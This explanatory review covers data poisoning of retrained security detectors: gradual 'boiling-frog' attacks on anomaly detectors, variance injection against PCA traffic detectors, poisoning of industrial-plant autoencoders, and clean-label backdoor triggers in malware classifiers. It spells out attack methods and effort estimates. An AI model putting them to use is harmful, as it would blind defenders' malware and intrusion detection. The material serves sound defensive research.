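# Data poisoning of security detectors that are retrained on attacker-influenced data

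## How do security detectors come to learn from data that attackers can write?

Data poisoning means supplying or altering training data so that the resulting model makes the errors an attacker wants. The first target was security software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 E2025 (NIST, 2025), dates the earliest known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that wrote signatures for internet worms by sending it traffic containing false patterns. An attack on a spam filter followed in 2008, and researchers have since demonstrated poisoning attacks on malware classifiers, intrusion detectors and many systems outside security.

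A detector here is a trained model that marks a file, connection or event as malicious or benign, or as normal or abnormal. Malware classifiers judge programs, and spam filters sort email. Network anomaly detectors learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag departures from it. User-behaviour analytics learn when and from where a person usually logs in and what they usually open, and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. All of these systems learn from telemetry, which is the security records collected about files, traffic, logins and processes. Anyone who sends an email, opens a connection or releases a program adds to those records, and attackers routinely do all three.

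### One file through the retraining pipeline

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a public service that runs submitted files past many antivirus products. It processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). Vendors also see files on the machines they protect. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025 (cited in *Trident*; Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

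Analysts cannot read files at that rate. *DRMD* (2025) compares an estimated maximum of 10,000 new apps a day on Google Play with a manual review capacity of about 80 samples a day at an average company. The estimates date from 2019 and 2016, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if either were substantially wrong.

Other software therefore does the labelling. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the common practice of collecting verdicts from nearly 70 antivirus engines through VirusTotal. The engines often disagree, so practitioners either trust one engine with a good reputation or count votes. Kamol and colleagues count votes. They label an app benign if no engine flags it and malware if four or more do, and they drop the apps in between. They call the result a weak label because it records only the verdicts of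 antivirus products, and nobody has checked the app itself.

The next step, feature extraction, turns the file into numbers. Static features, such as header fields, imported functions, text strings and byte counts, come from reading the file without running it. Dynamic features come from running it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs what the program does. In McNdroid, the static features of an app form a row of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the app requests a given permission. Extraction produced 501,525 entries, and filtering left 2,390.

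When labels require an expert, the vendor also has to choose which files to label, because reverse engineering and sandbox analysis are slow. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes a common strategy, which is to label only the new files whose labels would improve the model most. Engineers then either discard the old model and train a new one on all the data, or continue training the old model on the new labels. They validate the result on files held back from training, choose a threshold (the score above which a file counts as malicious), and deploy the model. This cycle, called the retraining pipeline, then repeats.

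Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, put the cycle into one line. Let D_T be the current training set, D_I the incoming feed and D_P the attacker's files. A decision function Γ gives each arriving file x the value 0 (benign), 1 (malicious) or ⊥ (rejected or left unlabelled). The next training set is

D′_T = D_T ∪ {(x, Γ(x)) : x ∈ D_I ∪ D_P and Γ(x) ≠ ⊥}.

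The attacker chooses the sample x, and the defender's labelling system assigns its label Γ(x). Much of the research on poisoning concerns what an attacker can do by choosing x, and how far that choice can influence Γ(x).

### Why vendors keep retraining

A vendor could keep outsiders from influencing a model by no longer retraining it, but the model would become less accurate because malicious and benign activity both change over time, which is called concept drift. In 2023 Chen and colleagues trained an Android malware classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed malware and with false alarms. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite that result among the reasons for monitoring drift.

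McNdroid is a recent study that covers a much longer period. Kamol and colleagues trained a decision-tree model on static features of apps from 2013 and never updated it. Its average F1, on a scale of 100, was 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7 on those from 2018 to 2025. F1 varied widely between years in the later periods, with standard deviations of 24 to 32 points. Part of the drop may also come from an outdated threshold or a changing share of malware in the test years. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks malicious apps above benign ones at any threshold, fell much less, from 98.4 to 84.0. When the same team used an adaptation method that labels 400 chosen apps a month and retrains, F1 was 87.0 for 2016 and 2017 and 70.5 for the years after. That method uses a different model, so the gain can't all be attributed to retraining.

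The loss is smaller over shorter periods, and no vendor leaves a model unchanged for twelve years. Saul and colleagues trained on Windows files from September 2019 and tested on files from the following twelve months. The F1 score of a static classifier that was never updated fell from 0.975 to about 0.91. Averaged over the months, it caught 93.6% of the malware, while the same kind of model with monthly updates caught 95.8%, a difference of 22 in every thousand malicious files.

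Some evidence suggests that better inputs could reduce the need to retrain. Alharbi and Syed note that the makers of EMBER2024, a large collection of features from Windows files, suggest their newest feature set resists drift from small changes over time. Trident combines a static classifier, behavioural rules written by a language model, and the same model's reading of sandbox reports. It held its F1 at 0.975 throughout a year of files from 2019 and 2020 without retraining, but that is weak evidence for giving up updates.

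Another option is to retrain only when a statistical test finds that the data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this policy with periodic retraining and no retraining. The best model without retraining averaged 84.2% accuracy, and the worst with periodic retraining averaged 93.3%. In one configuration, retraining only when the test detected a change came within 2% of the periodic result with less than half as many training runs. These figures are optimistic because the team tuned its models on the test data. The task was to tell one family of Android malware from another, which is easier to set up than detection. The statistical test also reads the incoming files, so an outsider who writes some of them could in principle influence when retraining happens.

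### Where an outsider can write

An outsider's influence differs from stage to stage. NIST separates control over training data from control over labels, and calls an attack "clean-label" when the attacker supplies items but does not control their labels. In its example, the upload described above, anyone can submit a binary to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or some other external method then labels it. The table applies that distinction to the whole cycle and adds control over which items are chosen.

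| Point in the cycle | What an outsider can do | Controls the features? | Controls the label? | Controls the choice of items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File collection | Upload files to a scanning service, or spread them to customers' machines | Yes, as long as the program still works | No | Decides what arrives, but not what the vendor keeps |
| Mail collection | Send messages | Yes | Usually not | Decides content and volume |
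| Traffic, sensor and login records | Generate activity from machines or accounts under their control | For their own activity only | Often there is no label, and whatever the detector accepts counts as normal | Decides timing and volume |
| Labelling | Change a file so that the labelling system errs (label spoofing) | Through the file | Indirectly | No |
| Selection for expert labelling | Make a file unusual enough to attract attention | Through the file | No | Indirectly |
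| Training, validation, deployment | Nothing without a break-in, although held-back test files may come from the same feed | No | No | No |

The row on traffic and sensors matters for anomaly detectors, which often have no labelling step that could stop a bad item. NIST describes detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from normal running because a plant's readings shift as it ages and its settings change. An attacker who can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals while this data is being collected can teach the detector to accept them, so it misses a real attack later.

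Attackers who break into the vendor's systems can change the model or the training code directly. NIST treats that as model poisoning or a supply-chain attack. Breaking in requires far more access than an upload does.

### What the attacker wants

NIST's taxonomy distinguishes three aims for poisoning. An availability attack degrades the whole model until it is unusable. In the 2008 spam attack, for example, the attackers' messages were recognisably spam, and correctly labelled as such, but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes how the model handles a few chosen items, such as a program the attacker wants the detector to pass, and leaves its other behaviour roughly as it was. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a rule that applies only when a chosen pattern,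 the trigger, is present. The attacker has to place the trigger in both the training data and the item meant to evade detection, and NIST notes that no other class of attack in the literature needs control at both stages. A backdoor attack can also be clean-label, meaning that every poisoned item is correctly labelled.

These categories are less distinct in practice. NIST classifies the industrial case under availability, but the resulting detector stays in service and misses real attacks, which an operator would more naturally call a blind spot. How many items the model gets wrong is a more useful guide than the category name.

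Evasion is a different attack with a similar result. The attacker alters only the item being judged and leaves the model unchanged. When the vendor finds the evasive file and adds it to the training data with the right label, the next version of the model may well catch it. In a poisoned model, the error is part of what the model has learned, so it can also miss items that the attacker never touched.

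Evasion and poisoning overlap more than their definitions suggest. According to earlier research cited by Saul and colleagues, malware developers often upload early versions of their programs to public scanners and revise the code until no engine flags it. They aim to evade detection, but under a labelling rule that treats zero detections as benign, the finished program can enter a training set with the wrong label, even if its author did not intend to poison it. Dolejš and colleagues use this overlap deliberately, building files that evade their own stand-in model and then feeding them into the pipeline. Their attacker is "gray-box", meaning one who knows roughly how the defender turns files into features but cannot see the defender's model or private training data.

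### Real files and feature vectors

Many experiments alter the feature vector, the row of numbers that the model receives, without changing the file itself. This makes little difference for pictures, since a picture with a few changed pixels is still a picture, but a changed program has to keep working. According to Ling and colleagues, a changed Windows file must still follow the file format, run, and do its malicious work. An attacker who wants to change one entry in the feature vector may find that no working file has the resulting combination of values. For example, adding a string to a program also changes its size and byte counts.

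Researchers call the set of actual files the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. Results from Dolejš and colleagues show the gap between the two. Files whose bytes they optimised with the help of a model's gradients evaded the stand-in detector only 0.3% of the time, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the bytes it changed and the features the detector reads. Working programs that the team refined by trial and error against the stand-in itself evaded it 50.8% of the time with the heaviest changes. An experiment on vectors alone therefore shows what a model could learn from bad data, but not whether anyone could deliver that data as files.

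### The measures

The poisoning experiment in the same paper illustrates the usual measures. Before the attack, the detector would catch 947 of the malicious files in a test set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files. Its recall is therefore 94.7%, and its false negative rate, the share of malicious files it misses, is 5.3%. It would also wrongly flag 32 benign files, a false positive rate of 3.2%.

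Dolejš and colleagues then added malicious files with benign labels at a poisoning rate (the share of the training set that the attacker supplied) of 2.85%. In a training set of a million files, that would be 28,500 files. After retraining the detector catches 860 of the 1,000 malicious files and misses 140, while false alarms fall to 9. F1 combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

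It falls from 0.957 to 0.920. Accuracy, the share of all 2,000 files that the detector judges correctly, falls from 95.8% to 92.6%. Both changes look milder than the change in the false negative rate, which more than doubles.

Much of the lost recall might return if someone lowered the retrained model's threshold, which had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, because the model's ability to rank malicious files above benign ones hardly changed. Recall fell less, to about 93%, at poisoning rates of 5% to 7% with more heavily altered files. When the same kinds of file carried correct labels, performance stayed stable, although the paper does not report those numbers. The team calls the evaluation preliminary. It used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning.

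The main measure for targeted attacks and backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's own test items that the poisoned model misclassifies as the attacker intended. It can change independently of the measures above. Suppose an attacker prepares 50 malicious files with a trigger, and the model classifies 45 of them as benign but still detects 947 of the 1,000 ordinary malicious files. The attack success rate is 90%, while the false negative rate on the ordinary test set is still 5.3%.

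## How can slow changes in ordinary activity shift what a detector calls normal?

Suppose an anomaly detector watches how much data an employee's account downloads each night. The average is 100 megabytes, and the alarm sounds at 50 megabytes above the average. An intruder who takes two gigabytes in one night will set off the alarm, but one who takes 140 megabytes every night won't. As those nights enter the training data, the average climbs towards 140 megabytes and the limit towards 190. The intruder can then take 180 megabytes a night, and keep taking more as the limit rises, without exceeding it on any night.

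In gradual poisoning, also known as a boiling-frog attack, the attacker poisons the model over several retraining rounds, in steps small enough for the detector to accept. The attack needs no false labels and exploits the same updates that let a detector adapt to concept drift. Its success depends mostly on how quickly old data stops influencing the detector and how much legitimate activity keeps arriving.

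### A centre and an alarm radius

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated both effects for about the simplest detector possible. It turns each record into a point, takes the average of its n training points as the centre c, and raises an alarm for any point x further than r from that centre:

alarm if ‖x − c‖ > r.

The detector adds points that raise no alarm to its training data, which moves the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point that is now outside the circle. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker can add points but not change or delete existing ones. They also assume the attacker always knows where the centre is, since anyone who can record the same traffic as the detector can estimate it.

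The attacker's best choice is a point right at the edge of the circle, on the line from the centre towards the target. A point closer in would pull the centre less, and the detector would reject one further out. If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on, because each newcomer counts for less in a growing average. After i attack points the centre has moved by

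D = r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n).

Solving for i gives the effort that a shift of D requires:

i ≈ n × (exp(D/r) − 1).

Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that the number of points an attacker must add grows exponentially with how far the attacker wants to shift the detector's normal region. If the detector starts with 1,000 points, shifting that region by three times its radius takes about 19,100 added points.

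A detector that never forgets is slow to follow real changes, so designers often give it a sliding window that holds a fixed number of points. Each attack point then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, and the effort is

i = nD/r.

The same shift of three radii now takes 3,000 points. Kloft and Laskov prove this for a window that discards an imaginary point at the current centre, which amounts to a weighted average in which old data gradually fade. They also prove that it holds on average for a window that discards a random point. They state that the result carries over to a window that discards its oldest point, but the attacker needs fewer points in that case. The first points discarded are legitimate ones near the original centre, so each replacement lies more than one radius from the point it replaces and moves the centre further. Working through the steps gives about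 1,670 points.

Kloft and Laskov also simulated a rule that discards the old point most similar to the new one. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, even though this rule might be expected to keep the training data varied. The shift grew faster when the data had more dimensions.

### Legitimate traffic pulls the centre back

These calculations let the attacker supply every new point. In most systems legitimate activity continues during the attack, and it pulls the centre back towards its original position. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the incoming points. When the centre has moved by D, an attack point pushes it r/n further out, and a legitimate point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when

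v × r = (1 − v) × D, so that D = r × v/(1 − v).

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore shift the centre by at most about a twentieth of the radius, however long the attack lasts. This limit does not depend on the window size n, so a longer window delays the shift without making it smaller. The table compares the three calculations for 1,000 training points.

| Shift of the centre | Attack points needed if the detector keeps all data | Attack points needed with a sliding window | Share of traffic needed if legitimate traffic continues |
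|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

The limit on the attacker's progress rests on the assumptions that the radius stays fixed and that the detector accepts every legitimate point, no matter how far the centre has moved. Legitimate points are also assumed to arrive independently of one another, from an unchanging distribution whose average is the original centre.

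That last assumption favours the defender. As the circle moves, legitimate points on the far side fall outside it, raise false alarms and stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a second detector, which returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating once its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. The largest average shift is then at most

r × (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

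If the attacker controls 5% of the traffic and false positives are limited to 0.5%, the attacker can move the centre by up to 0.058r, compared with 0.053r before. The formula also assumes that normal traffic doesn't change, which is harder to correct. Designers use a sliding window because traffic does change, and an attacker who pushes the centre in the same direction as a real trend will meet less resistance than the formula assumes.

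To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems with permission. Kloft and Laskov described each request by its three-byte sequences. Typical attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the circle, much closer than the three radii in the example above. At such distances, whether the detector discards old data makes little difference, as the first row of the table shows.

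When the simulated attacker controlled all new traffic and the window held 250 requests, every attack succeeded after fewer than 90 replacements. The attacks progressed about half as fast as the simple formula predicts. The team attributes the slower progress to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into valid web requests, an example of the gap between feature vectors and real files described earlier.

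When legitimate traffic is present, the formula predicts that an attacker must send between 5.5% and 15.2% of all requests to succeed, depending on the type of attack. Kloft and Laskov simulated one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

An attacker who must supply a large share of the data a detector retrains on probably faces a serious obstacle on a busy public website, where 15% of all requests would be hard to produce. The obstacle is much smaller when the detector models a single account or a little-used server, because an intruder there may generate most of the activity.

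### Principal components and network traffic

An attacker can also widen what counts as normal in one direction while leaving the centre roughly in place. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) did this to a detector for backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that connect cities and regions.

The detector, which Lakhina and colleagues had designed in 2004, uses principal component analysis (PCA). Traffic on different links rises and falls together, for example between day and night, so a few shared patterns describe most of it. PCA finds these patterns by looking for the directions in which the data vary most. In this case four patterns were enough. For each new measurement y, taken relative to the average, the detector computes

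e = y − PPᵀy,

where the columns of P are the four patterns and PPᵀy is the part of the measurement that they can reproduce. The remainder e is called the residual. A large residual means that traffic has appeared in an unusual combination of places, and the detector raises an alarm.

Rubinstein and colleagues imagined an attacker who controls one entry point to a network and plans a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a target. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends junk traffic of widely varying volume along the route the flood will take. PCA fits its patterns to variation in the traffic, so one of them shifts towards that route. When the flood comes, the retrained model can reproduce much of it, and the residual stays small.

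The team tested this on traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 sites. Volumes on 54 links were measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. It missed twice as many when junk traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 4%, and it missed 24% when the increase was 10%. In these tests, the attacker added more junk when the entry point was already busy, which worked better than switching a constant amount on and off at random. The attacker needed to know only the traffic at the entry point, which is far less than Kloft and Laskov assume.

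Spreading the poisoning over time worked better. When traffic volume on the route grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection. If those increases compound, they total nearly 16%, so the result isn't directly comparable with the one-week attack. But traffic never rose by more than 5% from one week to the next, and each week's model had been trained on the previous week's traffic. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes the same trade-off, in which the slow attack needs much less junk traffic and takes only moderately longer.

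Rubinstein and colleagues found that letting PCA keep more patterns did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes instead to find the patterns with a method from robust statistics, a branch of statistics that looks for estimates which a few extreme values cannot distort. For example, if someone changes the last of the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 to 1,000, the average jumps from 12 to about 209, but the median stays at 12.

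Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each departure from the mean, so a few large bursts of junk traffic have a large effect on the result, as they would on an average. A robust method uses the same training data but gives such bursts less weight, for example by measuring spread with the median size of the departures. The patterns it learns therefore stay closer to those of the legitimate traffic. With this change, the detector resisted the poisoning and had a significantly lower false positive rate under attack than the original.

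Another option is to screen the training data for outliers before retraining. Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, tested this idea on network coordinate systems, which give each computer a position on an imaginary map so that others can estimate how long a message to it will take. False reports can disrupt these systems, so earlier researchers had proposed filters to reject reports that looked out of place. Chan-Tin and colleagues made each false report only slightly wrong, so that the filter accepted it, and let the errors build up. Their attack caused more disruption than the attacks the filters were designed to stop. They concluded that outlier detection alone can't secure such a system. A filter has the same weakness as the detector it protects if it judges each item against data the attacker has already shifted.

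### Industrial plants

The next experiments seemed to contradict this. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that detectors guarding industrial plants were hard to poison, even though the simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could add poisoned data gradually.

The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. It is trained on normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. Physical laws relate a plant's readings to one another. If a tank's inlet is open and its outlet is closed, the level should rise, and a false level reading will conflict with the flow meter readings. The detector raised an alarm when its reconstruction error stayed above a threshold.

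The data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. They cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks, such as falsely reporting a low water level so that the controller overfills a tank. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten of these attacks, all involving false sensor readings. The attacker could change what one sensor reported, and both the controller and the detector received the false value. The detector learned only from data that had raised no alarm, so the attacker had to change the readings in small steps.

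The researchers could not hide any of the ten attacks at its original size. Four succeeded after being scaled down, but simple changes stopped them too. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three. The fourth, once scaled down, already stayed within the alarm threshold, and it failed when the researchers halved that threshold. On artificial signals, hiding a moderate attack sometimes took more poisoned data than there was original training data. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that the detector resisted poisoning because the readings were physically related and because the network was too small to learn the false values without also getting normal ones wrong.

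A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported that most attacks succeeded with the same plant data, type of detector and two methods of generating poison. One method moves the readings in steps from normal values towards the planned false ones. It hid six of the seven attacks in all four settings tested and the seventh in one. The other method uses the network's gradients to calculate each step, and it succeeded in 20 of the 28 combinations of attack and setting.

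Retraining does not explain the difference, because both studies retrained the detector after each round of poisoning. The experiments differed in other ways:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried | Ten, on level, pressure and flow sensors | Seven, all on water-level sensors |
| Source of the false readings | The recorded attacks themselves | The same changes applied to normal data |
| Size of the attacks | Often far outside the training range (one level reading reached 1.8 on a scale of 0 to 1) | Changes of 0.83 to 1.0, where the normal range is 1.0 wide |
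| Signals in the model | Two, or four in the follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Attacks hidden at full size | None | All seven with the shortest input sequence |

The size of the false readings is probably the most important difference. In the 2020 tests on artificial signals, an attack could be hidden if it stayed within the signal's usual range, but not if it exceeded the highest normal value. The recorded attacks mostly went well outside the usual range, and one pushed a flow-meter reading below its lowest normal value by more than 20 times the width of that range. The 2021 study left that attack out. It used simulated attacks because the recordings contain only the false readings, so the team could not tell what the sensors would have shown without the attacks.

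The size of the attacks may not fully explain why the poisoning failed in one study and succeeded in the other. Two of the attacks falsify the level of the plant's first tank, and both studies tested them with the same four signals, the same alarm threshold and an input sequence of two time steps. In 2020 the poisoning failed even after the researchers reduced the attacks to a quarter of the normal range. In 2021 it succeeded with the attacks at full size, using one or two poisoned samples. The later study rescaled the data, trained the network to a smaller error and described a final layer that limits its output. Neither paper tested these changes one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

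Most of the tests used a threshold of 0.2, which also helped the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues found that 0.05 would have produced no false alarms on the plant data with an established detection procedure. The attacker needed more poison at lower thresholds, and below a certain point some attacks failed. Longer input sequences also made poisoning harder, but slightly lowered the detector's average F1, from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. A third defence ran two detectors side by side, one with a short sequence and one with a long one. On artificial signals, an attack that needed five or eight poisoned samples against either detector alone needed 62 against both.

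With unlimited time, the attacker could make the detector accept almost anything the final layer allowed. The team considers such long campaigns impractical because the plant's own changes would undo the poisoning and a human operator might notice it. The team capped its tests at 300 rounds, partly to limit running time.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the tests on two sets of water-distribution data, one simulated and one from a physical test system (*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, 2022). On each dataset, at least one of the two methods hid the attack in every setting.

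The same paper also examined how much the attacker needs to know. The earlier attacks assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its learned weights. On artificial signals, some poison still worked when the defender had trained the same kind of network with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. When the defender used a convolutional network instead of an autoencoder, the attack failed in all 70 settings. The poison reduced the convolutional network's error on the planned attack by a comparable amount, but not enough to avoid an alarm.

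Recorded data also can't show how a real plant would react to false readings. If a sensor reports that a flow is too high, the controller closes a valve, other readings change, and the attacker has to adapt the next step to those changes. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues therefore moved to the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 controllers. Attacks worth hiding were hard to find, because the controllers compensated for small and medium changes, and large ones triggered a safety shutdown at once. After an extensive search, the team settled on four attacks, each of which falsified one sensor for two to three hours and caused a delayed shutdown elsewhere in the plant.

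## How can a hidden trigger enter a malware classifier, and how narrowly can it be aimed?

Gradual poisoning moves the boundary between normal and abnormal, which changes the verdict on everything near it. A backdoor instead adds one rule that applies only to files carrying the attacker's trigger, and it leaves almost all other verdicts unchanged.

Suppose a vendor trains a classifier on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious Windows programs. An attacker takes 200 other harmless programs, gives them the same unusual combination of header values and uploads them to a scanning service, where antivirus engines correctly label them benign. Once the vendor adds them to the next training set, every program in it with that combination is harmless, so the model can learn to treat the combination as evidence of harmlessness. The attacker then gives the same combination to a malicious program, and the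 retrained model may classify it as harmless.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, developed this clean-label attack for detectors that read static features. They argued that vendors can hardly avoid exposure to it, because a good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs and harmless software is so varied that vendors rely on outside feeds to cover it. An attacker cannot control the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines, but this attack requires only that those verdicts be correct.

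### The attacker's goal

Let F be the model that the vendor would have trained on clean data, and F_b the model it trains on poisoned data. Both give 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. X stands for ordinary files and X_b for malicious files with the trigger. The attacker wants

F_b(X) = F(X), F(X_b) = 1 and F_b(X_b) = 0.

The attacker wants the poisoned model to classify ordinary files as the clean model does, but to pass triggered malware that the clean model would have caught. If the clean model also passed that malware, the trigger would be an ordinary evasion trick that needed no poisoning. The attacker also wants to supply as few files and change as few features as possible.

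A model fits its decision boundary to all its training files, including many that resemble the poisoned ones in every respect except the trigger. These similar files counteract the poisoned ones. According to Severi and colleagues, the trigger can still work if there are many poisoned files, if few other files lie near them in feature space, or if the model already had low confidence in its predictions for that region.

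### How feature attributions guide the choice of pattern

To find a promising pattern, the attacker needs to know which features influence the model. The team used SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. A positive contribution pushes the prediction towards malware and a negative one towards benign. In a simplified case with three features, the contributions might be +2.0 for a suspicious imported function, −0.5 for a familiar file size and −0.3 for a common version number. They add up to +1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability of malware.

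Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how strongly it influences the classifier and toward which class. Severi and colleagues used these totals to build two kinds of trigger. For an "independent" trigger, they picked the features with the most influence toward either class and chose each feature's value separately, using values that were either rare in the data or common but not strongly associated with either class. These triggers have a strong effect, but once one includes three or four features, no real program has the same combination of values.

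To build a "combined" trigger, the attacker looks for a feature and a common value that together strongly indicate a benign file, then repeats the search among only the files that have that value. Each new value therefore occurs together with the earlier ones in real software. Hundreds or thousands of ordinary programs can share the finished pattern, even when it covers 32 features, so the poisoned files blend in. One filter removed all 6,000 poisoned files with independent triggers but found only about 200 of those with combined triggers.

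### From feature vectors to working programs

The main experiments used EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs. It has 2,351 features per file and 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues attacked a four-layer neural network and a LightGBM model, which combines many small decision trees.

When the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files, attacks using an eight-feature trigger succeeded against the tree model 97% of the time with 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and 69% of the time with 1,500. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

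The neural network was harder to attack, and trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 1%, combined triggers succeeded 95% of the time with 32 features and 99% with 128. Raising the poisoning rate could make the attack less successful. With one type of independent trigger covering 16 features, the success rate fell from 79% to 46% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 2%.

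The attacker did not need to see the vendor's model. A 16-feature trigger designed on the neural network cut the tree model's accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 percentage points, again at a 1% poisoning rate. An attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it.

Keeping the programs intact was a much greater restriction. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which turns text strings and function names into a fixed number of counts. An attacker can't easily work backwards from a desired count to a file, which left 35 features to edit directly. Some of these change together, so the team's editing tool could set only 17 reliably.

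The table compares triggers of similar size with and without this restriction, all at a 1% poisoning rate. The success rates are calculated from the team's reported accuracy figures.

| Detector | Type of trigger | Success with any 16 features | Success with the 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Independent, rare values | 99.8% | 41% |
| Trees | Independent, common values | Almost 100% | 44% |
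| Trees | Combined | 99.9% | 17% |
| Neural network | Independent, rare values | 66% | 59% |
| Neural network | Combined | 89% | 15% |

The team describes the attack as slightly less effective under this restriction, which fits the neural network with rare values but not the other rows. The triggers that blend in best lost the most effectiveness. Results also varied between experiments, and an attacker who could only query the tree model reached 55% with editable features. Raising the poisoning rate to 2% brought results close to the unrestricted attack's at 1%.

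The team could not add the trigger to some programs. They tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files and ran the modified files in a sandbox. They could add the trigger for the tree model to 75 of the harmless files, all of which still looked benign. Only 47 of the malicious files could be modified and still behaved maliciously, although 7 of the 100 had looked benign in the sandbox even before the change. Most failures occurred because a file was already larger than the size the trigger required.

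If that rate and the 44% in the table are independent, about 21 of every 100 existing malicious programs would both work and escape detection. An attacker who writes new malware can plan for the trigger from the start and should do better.

The attack also worked on other file types. Against a detector for malicious PDF files, a 30-feature trigger succeeded 79% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Against an Android detector with about 545,000 features, it succeeded 57% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2%. In the Android test, the attacker could only add entries to the list of hardware and permissions that an app requests.

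### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

A trigger of this kind works for any malware that carries it, which is more than most attackers need, since malware authors have little reason to protect one another. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, suspected that working for any malware also made the backdoor easier to find.

Yang and colleagues first tested whether a defender could recognise a model poisoned with the earlier attack. They used MNTD, a detection method that trains thousands of clean and deliberately poisoned models and learns to tell them apart by their outputs. They applied it to tree models trained on EMBER, half of them poisoned with combined triggers on the 17 editable features. The poisoning rate was 4%, which is high for this kind of attack. MNTD reached an AUC of 0.919, meaning that, given a random poisoned model and a random clean one, it gives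 the poisoned one the higher suspicion score about 92% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The share of poisoned models that MNTD catches is a separate figure, which depends on how many false alarms the defender accepts.

Jigsaw Puzzle looks for a trigger that works only on the attacker's own malware. Let T be that malware, R all other malware and B harmless apps. The trigger m is a list of features to switch on. The attacker searches for the m that makes this sum as small as possible:

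λ₁ × loss(T with m, benign) + λ₂ × loss(R with m, malicious) + λ₃ × loss(B with m, benign) + λ₄ × size of m.

Each loss is large when the model's answer is far from the one named in the brackets. The T term rewards triggers that hide the attacker's malware. The R term penalises triggers that hide anyone else's malware, and the B term penalises triggers that make harmless apps look malicious. The last term keeps the trigger small. Yang and colleagues set λ₁ to 5 and λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, so hiding the attacker's malware counted most.

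The best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, so the attacker trains a local model and alternates between improving the model and the trigger. The only poisoned samples that enter the vendor's training data are harmless, correctly labelled apps that contain the finished trigger.

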